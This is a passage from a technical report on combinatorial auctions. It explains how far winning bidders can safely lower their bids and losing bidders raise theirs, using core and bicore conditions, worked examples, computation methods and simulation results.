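If Dan takes no discount, Carol can take 3 and Erin 5, for a total of 8. If Dan takes a discount of 1, Carol can take only 2 and Erin only 4, for a total of 7. Both plans are maximal. Dan's discount lowers Carol's and Erin's limits by 1 each because his bid helps the allocation beat both of their offers for pairs.

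A change that exceeds the theorem's limit doesn't always make a winner lose. If Dan discounts by 1 and Erin by 5 while Carol keeps her bids, the original allocation is worth 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The seller then prefers Carol's offer of 7 for B and C, so Carol still wins but gets different items. This change is unsafe under the theorem's definition because the original allocation is no longer optimal.

In this auction, the only competition comes from the winners' own offers for other packages. If all three withdrew those offers and each bid only for the item they were winning, they could lower their bids almost to zero and still win. A constant discount doesn't allow this, because it lowers the offers for pairs by no more than it lowers the winning bids.

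One of the limits does apply to any kind of reduction. No reduction can push the winning total below V(N∖S), so for x* to stay optimal, the members' bids on it can't fall by more than V(N) − V(N∖S) in total. Under this limit, Carol, Dan and Erin can together lower their bids by the full 12. Bidders 2 and 3 in the running example can still lower theirs by at most 10 between them, because they don't control bidder 1's offer.

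The theorem covers which allocation wins, not whether discounting is worthwhile for the bidders, and Lahaie and colleagues say explicitly that their work is not directly concerned with incentives. In the running example, joint discounts raise the winners' profits under pay-as-bid but lower them under the Vickrey rule. If the winners open with honest bids and then each discount by 5, each makes a profit of 5 under either rule.

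The two rules give the same profit here because the discounts are maximal, so no winner can lower its bid further on its own and still win. Each winner's remaining marginal contribution is therefore zero, and its Vickrey payment equals its bid.

### When the individual limits are enough

Alice and Bob don't need to coordinate. Their individual limits of 2 and 7 add up to their joint limit of 9, so each can take its largest discount whatever the other does. This works for every group of bidders in an auction exactly when each coalition's joint marginal contribution is at least the sum of its members' individual ones:

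V(N) − V(N∖S) ≥ Σ [V(N) − V(N∖i)], summing over the bidders i in S.

Bikhchandani, de Vries and colleagues (2002), in *Ascending Auctions and Linear Programming*, call this condition "agents are substitutes". They compare it to a workplace where employees can gain by forming a union, because the employer would lose more if they all left together than the sum of its losses if each left alone. However, a joint limit on discounts that exceeds the sum of the bidders' individual limits doesn't let them lower their bids any further, because each bidder must still stay within its own limit.

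A stronger condition is bidder submodularity, under which a bidder adds less value, or at most the same, when it joins a larger group. In symbols, if S is contained in S′ and bidder i is in neither, then

V(S ∪ i) − V(S) ≥ V(S′ ∪ i) − V(S′).

This makes the individual limits sufficient because removing a coalition lowers V by at least the sum of its members' marginal contributions. If the members leave one at a time, the first departure lowers V by that member's marginal contribution. Each later member leaves a smaller set of bidders, so its departure lowers V by at least as much as if it had been the only one to leave.

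Bidder submodularity fails in the running example because bidder 3 adds nothing to bidder 1 alone but adds 10 when bidder 2 is also there.

Now suppose a fourth bidder offers 7 for a single item. If either winner left, this bidder would take its place and the total would fall from 20 to 17, so each winner can discount by at most 3. Both can safely do so together, since their new total of 14 still beats bidder 1's 10 and ties with the best allocation that includes bidder 4. The individual limits are therefore enough to keep joint discounts safe when bidder 4 takes part, but not otherwise, even though submodularity fails among the first three bidders in both cases.

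Ausubel and Milgrom prove that winners can all lower their bids by their individual limits at once and still win, whichever of the possible bidders take part, if and only if bidder submodularity holds. They state the result as Vickrey payoffs being in the core. This is equivalent because a winner's Vickrey payoff, measured by the bids, is the most it can lower its bid on its own and still win.

Bidder submodularity depends on all the bids together, but it is guaranteed if the goods are substitutes for each bidder separately. Goods are substitutes for a bidder if raising the price of some of them never makes the bidder want less of the others. When the goods are identical, this means each extra copy is worth no more to the bidder than the one before.

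Bidder 1 in the running example violates this, because it wants the second item only if it gets the first. Ausubel and Milgrom change their version of the example so that this bidder is willing to pay for each item separately. With the numbers used here, bidder 1 would offer 5 for one item and 10 for two:

| Who discounts | Limit if bidder 1 wants only the pair | Limit if bidder 1 offers 5 per item |
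|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Bidder 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Bidders 2 and 3 | 10 | 10 |

The joint limit is still 10, but bidders 2 and 3 no longer need to negotiate how to split it. Each can take a discount of 5 regardless of the other's discount. Bidder 2 can't take all 10, even if bidder 3 takes nothing, because bidder 1 would pay 5 for bidder 2's item.

Ausubel and Milgrom give an intuitive argument for why, in general, a bidder adds less value to a larger group when goods are substitutes. A bidder who joins a group takes some goods, leaving fewer for the others. Because the goods are substitutes, the remaining ones become more valuable to the rest of the group, as if the missing goods had become more expensive. The goods that a newcomer takes from a larger group would therefore have been worth more to the others, so the newcomer adds less.

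This argument fails with complements, where a bidder wants one item more if it also gets another. Even one such bidder can make the individual limits unsafe. Ausubel and Milgrom consider an auction of distinct items with at least four possible bidders, who may have any values that add up across items. If some bidder could also have values for which the goods are not substitutes, then there are values for the others at which the Vickrey payoffs fall outside the core. The individual limits can still be safe in some auctions with complements, as the example with the fourth bidder shows. But a seller who can't rule out complements can't assume that advice based on individual limits is safe for everyone to follow at once.

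These results are for auctions where bidders only buy. *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection* (Rostek and Yoder, 2025) studies auctions where bidders can also sell, for example by giving up spectrum or water rights they already hold. In these auctions, having substitute goods is neither necessary nor sufficient for the Vickrey payoffs to be in the core. The payoffs can fall outside the core even when the auction involves only one good, and can be inside it when some bidders see the goods as complements. Differences among the bidders matter more, both in how they substitute between goods and in how much they value an extra unit before the auction. When these differences are large, most of the gains come from trades among the bidders themselves, and the Vickrey payoffs are less likely to be in the core.

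## How far can losing bidders raise their bids before the winners change?

A single losing bidder i can raise its bids by at most V(N) − V(N,{i}) without changing the winning allocation, where V(N,{i}) is the highest total the seller can reach if bidder i must win. With one item and bids of 10 and 8, the loser can raise its bid by 2. Lahaie and colleagues introduce this limit as the counterpart of the largest discount a winner can take on its own. They call it the VCG raise, and this report uses the term Vickrey raise.

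If a losing bidder i raises its bids by μ, the best allocation in which it wins becomes worth V(N,{i}) + μ. The current winning allocation x* is still worth V(N), because i has no value for x* and still bids zero on it. So x* stays optimal exactly when μ is at most V(N) − V(N,{i}).

In the running example, bidder 1 bids 10 for the pair and loses to two bids of 10 for single items. Its Vickrey raise is 20 − 10 = 10, so it ties at a bid of 20 and wins above that. This threshold of 20 is also the Vickrey price that bidder 1 would pay for the pair. It does not depend on bidder 1's original bid; if that had been 4, the Vickrey raise would have been 16.

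A constant raise adds the same amount to all of a bidder's bids, so the package closest to winning determines the limit. If a bidder needs 6 more to win A and 4 more to win B, its Vickrey raise is 4, and with any larger raise it wins B.

### When several losers raise

Suppose now that bidder 1 bids 10 for the pair, and bidders 2 and 3 each bid 2 for one item. Bidder 1 wins. If bidder 2 had to win, the seller would do best to sell the other item to bidder 3, for a total of 4. Bidder 2's Vickrey raise is therefore 10 − 4 = 6, and so is bidder 3's. Either could bid 8 without displacing bidder 1, as long as the other stayed at 2 and the seller broke the tie in bidder 1's favour. If both bid 8, they would win with a total of 16, which is 6 more than bidder 1's bid.

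Together, bidders 2 and 3 can raise by at most 6 before they displace bidder 1. In general, a set of losers' raises leaves the winners in place if, for every coalition T among them,

Σ μ_j ≤ V(N) − V(N,T), summing over the bidders in T.

This follows from the exact formula for raises. After the members of T raise their bids, the seller's best total is the largest value of V(N,T′) + Σ μ_j over the subsets T′ of T, and the total for x* is still V(N). So x* remains optimal if none of these values exceeds V(N), which gives one inequality for each subset.

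How much the joint limits matter depends on whether the losers can win together. Vangerven, Goossens and Spieksma (2020), in *Using Feedback to Mitigate Coordination and Threshold Problems in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example with three items and six bidders, each of whom bids on one package:

| Bidder | Package | Bid | Vickrey raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | 80 | (wins) |
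| 2 | A and B | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | A | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | B | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | C | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | A and B | 30 | 30 |

Bidders 2 and 5 want different items and bid 70 in total, so they can raise their bids by a combined 10. Bidders 3, 4 and 5 bid 60 in total and can raise by a combined 20. Bidders 5 and 6 can raise by a combined 30. Bidders 2 and 3 both want A, so they can't both win, and V(N,{2,3}) is minus infinity. The inequality for that pair therefore holds however much they raise, so each can raise its bid to its own limit whatever the other does.

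Bidder 5 belongs to all three groups, so any raise it makes reduces how much the other bidders in each group can raise. If bidder 5 doesn't raise, bidder 2 can raise by 10, bidders 3 and 4 by a combined 20, and bidder 6 by 30, for a total of 60. If bidder 5 raises by 10, those limits fall to 0, 10 and 20, and the total, including bidder 5's raise, falls to 40.

Losers who compete for unrelated items don't affect each other either. In the auction where Alice wins a painting with a bid of 10 against 8 and Bob wins a clock with 10 against 3, the two losers can raise their bids by up to 2 and 7. Their joint limit is 20 − 11 = 9, the sum of their individual limits, so it adds no further restriction. Joint limits matter when losers need each other's bids to win, as bidders 2 and 3 do against bidder 1.

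### The threshold problem

The analysis so far doesn't depend on what the items are worth to the bidders. If bidders 2 and 3 value an item at 2 each, and bids can't exceed values, neither can raise their bid at all, even though the limit of 6 is still correct.

Suppose instead that each values an item at 7 and bidder 1 values the pair at 10. Bidders 2 and 3 should win, since 14 is more than 10. Neither can do it alone without bidding 8, which is above its value. Under pay-as-bid they need bids that add up to 10 (or slightly more, to avoid a tie), and they can reach that in many ways:

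| Bidder 2's bid | Bidder 3's bid | Bidder 2's profit | Bidder 3's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Every dollar that one of them adds saves the other a dollar, so each would rather the other raised their bid. If both hold out, bidder 1 wins the items despite valuing them at 4 less. This is the threshold problem, a name that Vangerven and colleagues trace to a 1998 paper by Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad. Winners who share a discount also disagree about the split, but if their talks fail they can leave their bids unchanged and keep their items, whereas losers who can't agree on a raise win nothing.

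In *Coalition-based Pricing in Ascending Combinatorial Auctions*, Bichler, Hao and Adomavicius describe how a bidder might exploit this in an auction with rising prices. A large bidder values two items at 10 together, and two small bidders value one item each at 8. If the first small bidder stops at 2.50, the second must bid 7.50 to win. The first then earns 5.50 and the second 0.50. This works only if the first bidder has guessed the second's value correctly. If the second valued its item at 7, both would lose. Bichler and colleagues cite Sano's (2012) result that bidders who know only the distribution of the others' values may stop too early in equilibrium, so that the large bidder wins when it shouldn't.

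Vickrey payments avoid the threshold problem as long as bidders act alone, because the rule is strategy-proof. If bidders 2 and 3 each bid their honest value of 7, they win and pay 3 each. The seller then gets only 6, even though bidder 1 offered 10.

Losing bidders have to find each other before they can argue about who should raise their bids. Vangerven and colleagues call this the coordination problem. In their six-bidder example, bidder 5 could displace bidder 1 by joining bidder 2 and jointly bidding 10 more, or by joining bidders 3 and 4 and jointly bidding 20 more. A bidder who sees only its own bids and the winning ones can't tell that either group exists.

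The seller can calculate this limit because it has all the bids. Bichler and colleagues propose that it announce a "coalitional winning level", the lowest total that a group of losers must bid to win the packages they want. In their example, four small bidders each bid 10 for a different item, and a large bidder bids 100 for all four. Each small bidder values its item at 50 but would have to bid 70 to win if the others stayed at 10, so each would give up. As a group, they need 100 in total, or 25 each. If every bidder wants one package, the coalitional winning level is the group's current bids plus its joint raise limit, here 40 + 60.

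The total does not determine how much each bidder pays. Bichler and colleagues consider splitting the missing amount by package size, by current bid or equally. They also propose a rule based on the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain according to what each member adds to the groups it could join. Here the gain is the difference between the total the members would have to bid if each tried to win alone and the total they have to bid as a group. For the four small bidders this is 280 − 100 = 180. Since the four are in identical positions, each gets 45 off its solo price of 70 and again bids 25. Under this rule, no smaller part of the group would do better by trying to win without the rest, but each member would still rather have a partner pay more than pay 25 itself.

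Vangerven and colleagues tested whether real bidders hold out by running 192 auctions with 324 students in Leuven. Several small bidders faced one large bidder, and the students could not bid above their assigned values. In some auctions, they saw only the winning bids. In others, they also saw the price at which each of their bids would win if no other bid changed, and the price below which it had no chance. In the rest, they saw all of this and the total amount by which a group of bids would have to rise to win, sometimes with a suggestion to split that amount equally.

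Group information helped when the small bidders had a slight advantage over the large one and the auction had three items. The final allocations achieved 99.3% of the highest possible value on average, against 98.5% with individual prices only and 97.9% with the winning bids only. With six items, group information did no better than individual prices. With three items and a large advantage for the small bidders, the suggested split lowered the average to 97.5%, whereas individual prices led to the best allocation every time.

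Vangerven and colleagues say the harm arose partly because many small bidders could have afforded to win alone. From the suggestion, they learned that a smaller raise would be enough if others joined in. When only some did, the auction could close before they caught up. These differences are small, and they were tested at a lenient 10% significance level. The free-riding that theory predicts may therefore be real but modest, at least among students with capped bids. Bichler and colleagues report no free-riding in their experiments, where the auction used the group prices as asking prices.

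### Winners and losers changing their bids together

Limits that are safe for winners and losers separately may not be safe together. In the running example, where all three bids are 10, bidders 2 and 3 can safely discount by 5 each, and bidder 1 can safely raise by 5. If all three change their bids by these amounts at once, bidder 1's bid of 15 beats the combined 10 from bidders 2 and 3.

The exact formula for combined changes shows what to require instead. When the winners in S discount and the losers in T raise, x* falls to V(N) minus the discounts. Each rival allocation gains the raises of the losers who win in it, and it escapes the discounts of any winners who bid nothing on it. Comparing the two gives the bicore, which Lahaie and colleagues define as the set of non-negative discounts π and raises μ such that

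Σ π_i (over S) + Σ μ_j (over T) ≤ V(N) − V(N∖S,T)

for every pair of sets S and T. The last term is the best total the seller could reach if the bids of S did not count and everyone in T had to win. If T is empty, this is the core inequality for joint discounts, and if S is empty, it is the inequality for joint raises.

S and T must not share any bidders. Lahaie and colleagues write the inequality for all pairs, but if S and T both consisted of the same single winner, the right-hand side would be V(N) − V(N) = 0 and that winner could never discount. Their examples allow winners to discount, and their proof for auctions where each bidder gets at most one item uses only pairs that don't overlap.

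For a single item with bids b₁ > b₂ > b₃ and so on, the bicore requires

π₁ + μ_i ≤ b₁ − b_i for every loser i.

With bids of 10, 8 and 5, the winner's decrease and the second bidder's increase can total at most 2, and the winner's decrease and the third bidder's increase can total at most 5. The two losers' increases don't limit each other, because the two can't both win. Equivalently, for any price between 8 and 10, the winner can lower its bid to that price and every loser can raise its bid to it. The winner and the second bidder could each change their bid by 2 if the other's stayed fixed, but if both do so, the winner drops to 8, the second bidder rises to 10, and they swap places.

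In the running example, the inequalities are:

| Who discounts | Who raises | V(N∖S,T) | Limit on the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Bidder 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bidder 2 | Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Bidders 2 and 3 | Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Bidder 2 | Bidder 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bidders 2 and 3 | Bidder 1 | 10 | 10 |

(Bidder 3 has the same limits as bidder 2.) The last row implies all the others, so the only condition is

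μ₁ + π₂ + π₃ ≤ 10.

If bidder 1 raises by 2 and the others discount by 4 each, the two sides tie at 12. In an earlier example, bidder 1 raised by 5 and the others discounted by 3 each. Those changes added up to 11, and bidder 1 won by 15 to 14.

Losing bidders may not use all of this room. If bidder 1 values the pair at 10, it will never raise its bid, at least under pay-as-bid. Reserving all 10 of the room for it would leave the winners with no discount, although they could safely have taken the full 10. But a seller who sees only bids doesn't know whether bidder 1 has already bid its full value.

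Not every winner has to share a limit with every loser. In the auction for the painting and the clock, Alice's discount and the painting rival's raise can total at most 2, and Bob's discount and the clock rival's raise can total at most 7. Alice's discount and the clock rival's raise can total at most 9, but this limit already follows from the other two.

The idea of assigning a value to a pair of coalitions comes from an older branch of game theory. Bilbao, Fernández and colleagues (2007), in *The core and the Weber set for bicooperative games*, use it for decisions where some people support a proposal, some oppose it and the rest are neutral, such as when the joint owners of a building decide whether to hire a gardener. The inequalities in their core have the same form as those of the bicore, but their core also requires the players' payoffs to add up to a fixed total, which is the value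 when everyone supports the proposal minus the value when everyone opposes it.

In an auction, the second of these values would be V(∅,N), the best total when every bidder must win. This is usually impossible, as in the running example, so the fixed total would be infinite. The bicore doesn't require a fixed total, because the seller keeps whatever the bidders don't take as discounts. It is also never empty, since leaving all bids unchanged satisfies every inequality. The bicore keeps discounts and raises as separate numbers, whereas Bilbao and colleagues give each player a single payoff that only has to be divisible into two suitable parts.

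### Why the bicore gives exactly the safe changes

Lahaie and colleagues call a set of changes valid if winners don't raise, losers don't discount, and no winner's discount exceeds its bid on any optimal allocation. A bidder who wins in one optimal allocation and loses in another counts as both, so it can't change its bids at all. Their main theorem, Theorem 2, says that the following two statements are equivalent:

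- The discounts and raises are in the bicore.
- They are valid, and every optimal allocation stays optimal, whichever bidders apply their changes.

Winners are barred from raising their bids because other bidders might come to rely on those raises, even though a winner who raises all its bids only makes x* harder to beat. Suppose Alice raised her winning bid for the painting from 10 to 15. Her rival could then go from 8 to 13 without changing the winner, but if Alice went back to 10, she would lose.

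Start with the second statement. Suppose the changes are valid and safe, and take any two sets S and T with no bidder in common. Let the members of S discount and the members of T raise. Each discount fits within the bidder's bid on x*, and nobody who raises has any value for x*, so the new total for x* is

V(N) − Σ π_i (over S).

Now choose a challenger: an allocation x in which everyone in T wins and the bids from outside S reach V(N∖S,T). After the raises, those same bidders contribute V(N∖S,T) + Σ μ_j to its total. The members of S may also bid on x, but whatever they add is at least zero. Since x* is still optimal,

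V(N) − Σ π_i ≥ V(N∖S,T) + Σ μ_j.

Moving the discounts and V(N∖S,T) each to the other side of the inequality gives the bicore inequality for S and T. If no allocation lets everyone in T win, V(N∖S,T) is minus infinity and the inequality holds automatically.

This half of the proof works only if the members of T add their full raises to their bids on the challenger. The definition of a raise lets a bidder increase a zero bid by less than the full amount, so "safe" has to mean safe for every permitted version of the raise, including the largest. Capping bids at true value causes a similar problem. If bidders 2 and 3 in the threshold example each value an item at 2, they could announce raises of 1,000 without displacing bidder 1, because the cap would prevent them from bidding that much. The theorem is therefore best read as a statement about bids alone, with the cap applied afterwards.

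For the other direction, suppose the changes are in the bicore. The inequalities for single bidders then imply that the changes are valid. A loser's marginal contribution is zero, so it can't discount. A winner i has V(N,{i}) = V(N), so it can't raise. A winner's discount is at most its marginal contribution, which never exceeds its bid on x*. Lahaie and colleagues derive validity from a result they present as a corollary of the theorem, which looks circular. The direct argument here avoids that problem.

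It remains to show that no rival allocation x can overtake x*. Divide the members of S into those whose bids on x are at least as large as their discounts and those whose bids on x drop to zero, and call the second group S⁻. Let T⁺ be the members of T who win in x. The new total for x is then at most

[old bids on x from everyone outside S⁻] − Σ π_i (over S outside S⁻) + Σ μ_j (over T⁺).

Everyone in T⁺ wins in x, so the bracket is at most V(N∖S⁻,T⁺). The bicore inequality for S⁻ and T⁺ says that this is at most

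V(N) − Σ π_i (over S⁻) − Σ μ_j (over T⁺).

When we substitute this for the bracket, the raises cancel and the two sums of discounts combine into one sum over all of S. The new total for x is therefore at most V(N) − Σ π_i, which is the new total for x*.

In the running example, suppose bidders 2 and 3 each discount by 4 and bidder 1 raises by 2. The total for x* falls from 20 to 12. In the rival allocation, bidder 1 gets the pair and is in T⁺, while bidders 2 and 3 bid nothing and so belong to S⁻. The bicore inequality limits that allocation's old total to 20 − 8 − 2 = 10. Bidder 1's raise adds back the 2, so the new total is at most 12.

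### Does the theorem need agent free disposal?

Lahaie and colleagues use agent free disposal in the first half of the proof, to choose a challenger in which everyone in S loses. The second half only compares bids on allocations that already exist, so it doesn't use the assumption. With their choice, the challenger's new total is exactly V(N∖S,T) + Σ μ_j. But it is enough for the proof that the total is at least this large, which is true without the assumption because discounted bids never go below zero. Using the weaker claim also avoids a small gap, because agent free disposal, as they define it, guarantees the remaining bidders' total after the seller drops S, but not that everyone in T still wins.

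In the earlier video break example, the bids are 6 for the whole break and 10 each for two short advertisements that must run together. When the seller ignores bidder 2's bids, the best allocation is worth 10, and bidder 2 wins in it. After a discount of 4, bidder 2 still bids 6 in that allocation, so the challenger is worth 16, not 10. The exact equality fails, but the inequality gives the correct limit on bidder 2's discount, 20 − 10 = 10.

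Agent free disposal matters if the seller computes V(N∖S) by removing the members of S instead of ignoring their bids. In the video break, removing bidder 2 gives a value of 6, so a seller using that figure would allow bidder 2 a discount of 14 on a bid of 10. With the correct definition, bidders 2 and 3 can each discount by at most 10, and their discounts plus bidder 1's raise can total at most 14.

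## How are these limits computed, and what happens when bidders follow them?

To tell every bidder its Vickrey discount or raise, the seller has to solve the winner determination problem once for the auction itself and once for each bidder. Joint limits take far more computation. The bicore has an inequality for every combination of winners who discount and losers who raise. Each bidder either takes part or doesn't, so an auction with n bidders has 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations, which is 7 in the running example and 1,048,575 with 20 bidders. Each inequality also contains its own value V(N∖S,T), which the seller finds by solving another winner determination problem.

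### Adding inequalities only when needed

Most of these inequalities never matter, because a few tight ones usually imply the rest. Day and Raghavan (2005), in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, therefore start with a handful and add another only when the current plan violates it. They use this method, constraint generation, to calculate payments in the core. Since a payment is just a bid less a discount, the same method finds safe joint discounts:

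1. Give each winner its Vickrey discount.
2. Take the discounts off the winners' bids and solve the auction again.
3. If no allocation beats the original one, stop.
4. Otherwise, let S be the discounting winners whose new bids add nothing to the allocation that now wins. Add the core inequality for S, find the discounts with the largest total that satisfy every inequality so far, and go back to step 2.

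The set S always gives a violated inequality. Discounts by winners outside S reduce the totals of the old and new allocations equally, so they cancel when we compare the two. The new allocation can then have the higher total only if the combined discounts of the members of S exceed V(N) − V(N∖S).

The seller doesn't need to solve another auction to find V(N∖S), because it equals the total that bidders outside S originally bid for the new allocation. If another allocation were worth more to those bidders, it would have won in step 2.

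In the running example, bidders 2 and 3 each start with a Vickrey discount of 10. They then bid zero, so bidder 1 wins with its 10 for the pair, and S contains bidders 2 and 3. The new inequality is

π₂ + π₃ ≤ 20 − 10 = 10.

Many pairs of discounts now give the largest total of 10. Day and Raghavan break such ties by minimizing the largest gap between any winner's payment and its Vickrey payment, which here gives each winner a discount of 5. When the seller solves the auction again, the two bids of 5 tie with bidder 1's bid of 10, and the method stops.

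Day and Raghavan's example has three items and eight bidders. Bidders 1, 2 and 3 win, with Vickrey payments of 10 each. Solving the auction again shows that bidders 1 and 2 must pay at least 28 between them, so the payments become 14, 14 and 10. The next round shows that bidders 1 and 3 must pay at least 26 between them, and the payments become 16, 12 and 10. After that, no allocation beats the original one. Bidder 1's payment counts towards both requirements, so raising it in the second round left less for bidder 2 to pay.

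The method always ends, because it can add only finitely many inequalities and discounts of zero satisfy them all. It may need a huge number of rounds in the worst case, but each round solves an ordinary winner determination problem with different bids, so software that can run the auction can also run each round.

The exact formula for combined changes extends Day and Raghavan's method, which doesn't consider raises, to the bicore. The seller applies the discounts and raises, then solves the auction again. If a different allocation wins, the violated inequality is the one for the discounting winners who add nothing to that allocation and the raising losers who win in it. The seller has to know which outcomes each loser values, because a raise can turn a bid of zero into a positive one.

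Lahaie and colleagues suggest an approach that needs less computation for ad exchanges, which must sell each break in real time. The exchange could use past auctions to guess which inequalities are likely to matter and enforce only those. Vickrey feedback is the extreme case, since it enforces only the inequalities for single bidders. Leaving inequalities out never makes the advice too cautious, but it may make it unsafe for the coalitions whose inequalities are missing.

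### When the software stops early

In a large auction, the software may stop before it has found the best allocation, once it can prove that its current one is within some amount ε of the best. Suppose that each computed value is too low by at most ε. The computed limit for S and T is then

[V(N) − e₀] − [V(N∖S,T) − e₁] = V(N) − V(N∖S,T) + e₁ − e₀,

where e₀ and e₁ are both between 0 and ε. The limit is therefore off by at most ε, in either direction. The errors can't add up to 2ε because both values err on the low side.

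A limit that is too high can make a bidder lose its items. In the earlier auction with Carol, Dan and Erin, the winning total is 12 and the best total without Carol is 9, from Erin's offer for A and C, so Carol can discount by up to 3. If the software stops at the allocation that sells B to Erin and C to Dan, it finds a total without Carol of only 8 and reports a limit of 4. If Carol then discounts by 4, the original allocation's total falls to 8, and Erin wins A and C with her offer of 9.

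To be safe, the seller can replace V(N∖S,T) with the upper bound that such software also provides, and V(N) with the total actually found. The limit may then be too low, but never too high. How far it falls short depends on the size of the whole auction. A gap of 0.1% in an auction worth $1 billion is $1 million, which may be more than a small bidder's entire limit.

Step 3 of constraint generation has the same weakness. Software that stops early can miss an allocation that is ahead by less than ε, so the final discounts may exceed some joint limit by up to ε.

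### When each bidder wins at most one item

The calculation is much easier if no bidder can win more than one item, as when advertisers bid different amounts for different positions in a break and there is time for any combination of ads. This is the assignment problem, and a single linear programme replaces the long list of inequalities. The programme chooses a price p_j for each item and a discount π_i and raise μ_i for each bidder, none of them negative, to minimise

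Σ p_j + Σ π_i

subject to

π_i − μ_i ≥ b_ij − p_j for every bidder i and item j,

where b_ij is bidder i's bid for item j. With 20 bidders and 10 items, that makes 200 constraints instead of about a million.

The smallest possible total is V(N). In any solution, a winner's discount is its bid for the item it wins minus that item's price, and a loser's discount is zero. The constraints then require the prices to be market-clearing, meaning that no winner would do better with another item at that item's price, and no loser's raised bid exceeds the price of any item.

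Suppose three bidders make these bids for two items:

| Bidder | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

Bidder 1 wins A and bidder 2 wins B, for a total of 13. Without bidder 1 the best total is 8, and without bidder 2 it is 10, so their discounts can be at most 5 and 3. Both can take the full discount, since the combined 8 is within their joint limit of 13 − 3 = 10. If bidder 3 must win, the best total is 10, with bidder 3 getting B and bidder 1 keeping A, so bidder 3 can raise its bid by at most 3.

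When winners and losers change their bids together, the limits are

π₁ + μ₃ ≤ 13 − 8 = 5 and π₂ + μ₃ ≤ 13 − 10 = 3.

Each dollar that bidder 3 adds takes a dollar off both winners' limits. The linear programme expresses this through the prices:

| Price of A | Price of B | Bidder 1's discount | Bidder 2's discount | Bidder 3's largest raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
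| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These solutions form a lattice, which means that taking the lower price for each item from any two solutions gives a solution, as does taking the higher price for each item. For example, prices of 6 and 5 solve the programme, and so do prices of 7 and 3. The lower prices, 6 and 3, are therefore also a solution, as are the higher prices, 7 and 5. So one solution has the lowest possible price for every item, and another has the highest.

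Leonard proved in 1983 that all the winners receive their Vickrey discounts at once at the lowest prices, here 3 and 2. Lahaie and colleagues prove that all the losers likewise receive their Vickrey raises at once at the highest prices, here 8 and 5. In these auctions, winners therefore don't have to share a joint discount among themselves, nor losers a joint raise, and limits bind jointly only between winners and losers.

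Lahaie and colleagues also state that every pair of discounts and raises in the bicore is a solution of the programme. The example contradicts this. Bidder 1 can safely discount by 5 while nobody else changes their bids, but the programme would then require prices of 3 for A and 5 for B. At those prices bidder 2 would rather have A, which it could buy for 3 less than its bid.

A slightly weaker statement holds if every bidder values every item: a set of changes is safe exactly when some solution has discounts and raises at least as large for every bidder. Given any safe set of changes, we first apply only the losers' raises. By Leonard's result, some solution for the raised bids gives every winner its new Vickrey discount, and no safe discount can be larger than that. Conversely, every solution is safe, and making a safe change smaller keeps it safe. For example, the solution with prices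 of 3 and 2 covers bidder 1's discount of 5.

### What happens when bidders follow the advice?

Lahaie and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback. Vickrey feedback gives each bidder its individual limit. Core feedback gives the winners the largest total discount that is jointly safe for them and, separately, gives the losers their largest jointly safe total raise. Bicore feedback sets discounts and raises together, so the advice stays safe if all winners and losers follow it.

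In the running example, Vickrey feedback makes the bids cycle. Suppose all three bidders value what they want at 10 and start by bidding 10. Bidders 2 and 3 learn that they could each bid zero, so both lower their bids to just above zero and bidder 1 wins. Bidder 1 now learns that it could bid almost nothing, while bidders 2 and 3 each learn that they need to bid about 10. All three follow this advice, so bidders 2 and 3 win again at 10 each, and the cycle repeats.

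With core feedback, bidders 2 and 3 lower their bids to just above 5 and keep them there. Bicore feedback also stops the cycle, but if it reserves the whole limit for bidder 1, nobody changes their bids and the winners keep paying 10 each.

To see how often such cycles occur, Lahaie and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 auctions from the logs of a video-advertising exchange. Each had three to five bidders and tight limits on the number and total length of the ads. The simulation treated the logged bids as the bidders' true values and started each bidder at a random discount from its value. Each bidder's bid increment was a tenth of its value. In each round, every winner lowered its bid by its recommended discount less the increment. Every loser raised its bid by its recommended raise plus the increment, but never above its value.

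A run ended when total bids changed by less than 1% from one round to the next, when the bids returned to those of an earlier round, or after 20 rounds.

| Bidders | Feedback | Converged | Cycled | Average rounds | Average share of best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Vickrey | 90.44% | 8.42% | 5.60 | 99.50% |
| 3 | Core | 99.90% | 0% | 5.40 | 100% |
| 3 | Bicore | 99.88% | 0% | 7.11 | 100% |
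| 4 | Vickrey | 98.38% | 1.27% | 5.38 | 99.82% |
| 4 | Core | 99.91% | 0% | 5.31 | 100% |
| 4 | Bicore | 99.09% | 0% | 6.77 | 100% |
| 5 | Vickrey | 99.83% | 0.17% | 4.97 | 99.97% |
| 5 | Core | 99.91% | 0% | 4.95 | 100% |
| 5 | Bicore | 99.64% | 0% | 5.58 | 100% |

With Vickrey feedback, auctions cycled most often when there were three bidders, at a rate of one in twelve. Cycles became rarer with more bidders, perhaps because extra competition tightens the individual limits, as the fourth bidder did in an earlier example. But the cycles that did occur wasted more value. When the simulation detected a cycle, the allocation achieved on average 96% of the best possible value with three bidders, but only 83% with five.

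Core feedback did about as well as bicore feedback and needed fewer rounds, so the bicore's stronger guarantee added little in these auctions. But Lahaie and colleagues show one auction in which bids swung back and forth under core feedback before settling, while under bicore feedback they moved more steadily to the same end point.

The simulation doesn't show how strategic bidders would respond, because its bidders follow the advice mechanically. In the running example, bidder 2 could easily take advantage of core feedback by opening at 1 instead of 10. The winning total would then be 11, and the two winners could lower their bids by only 1 in total. With an even split of that reduction and no increments, bidder 2 would pay 0.50 and bidder 3 would pay 9.50, whereas each would have paid 5 if both had opened at 10.

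The simulated bidders also face the same rivals with the same values in every round, while a real advertiser faces a new auction each time. The 100% figures measure success against the logged bids, which advertisers may already have set below their true values.

### Telling bidders what it takes to win

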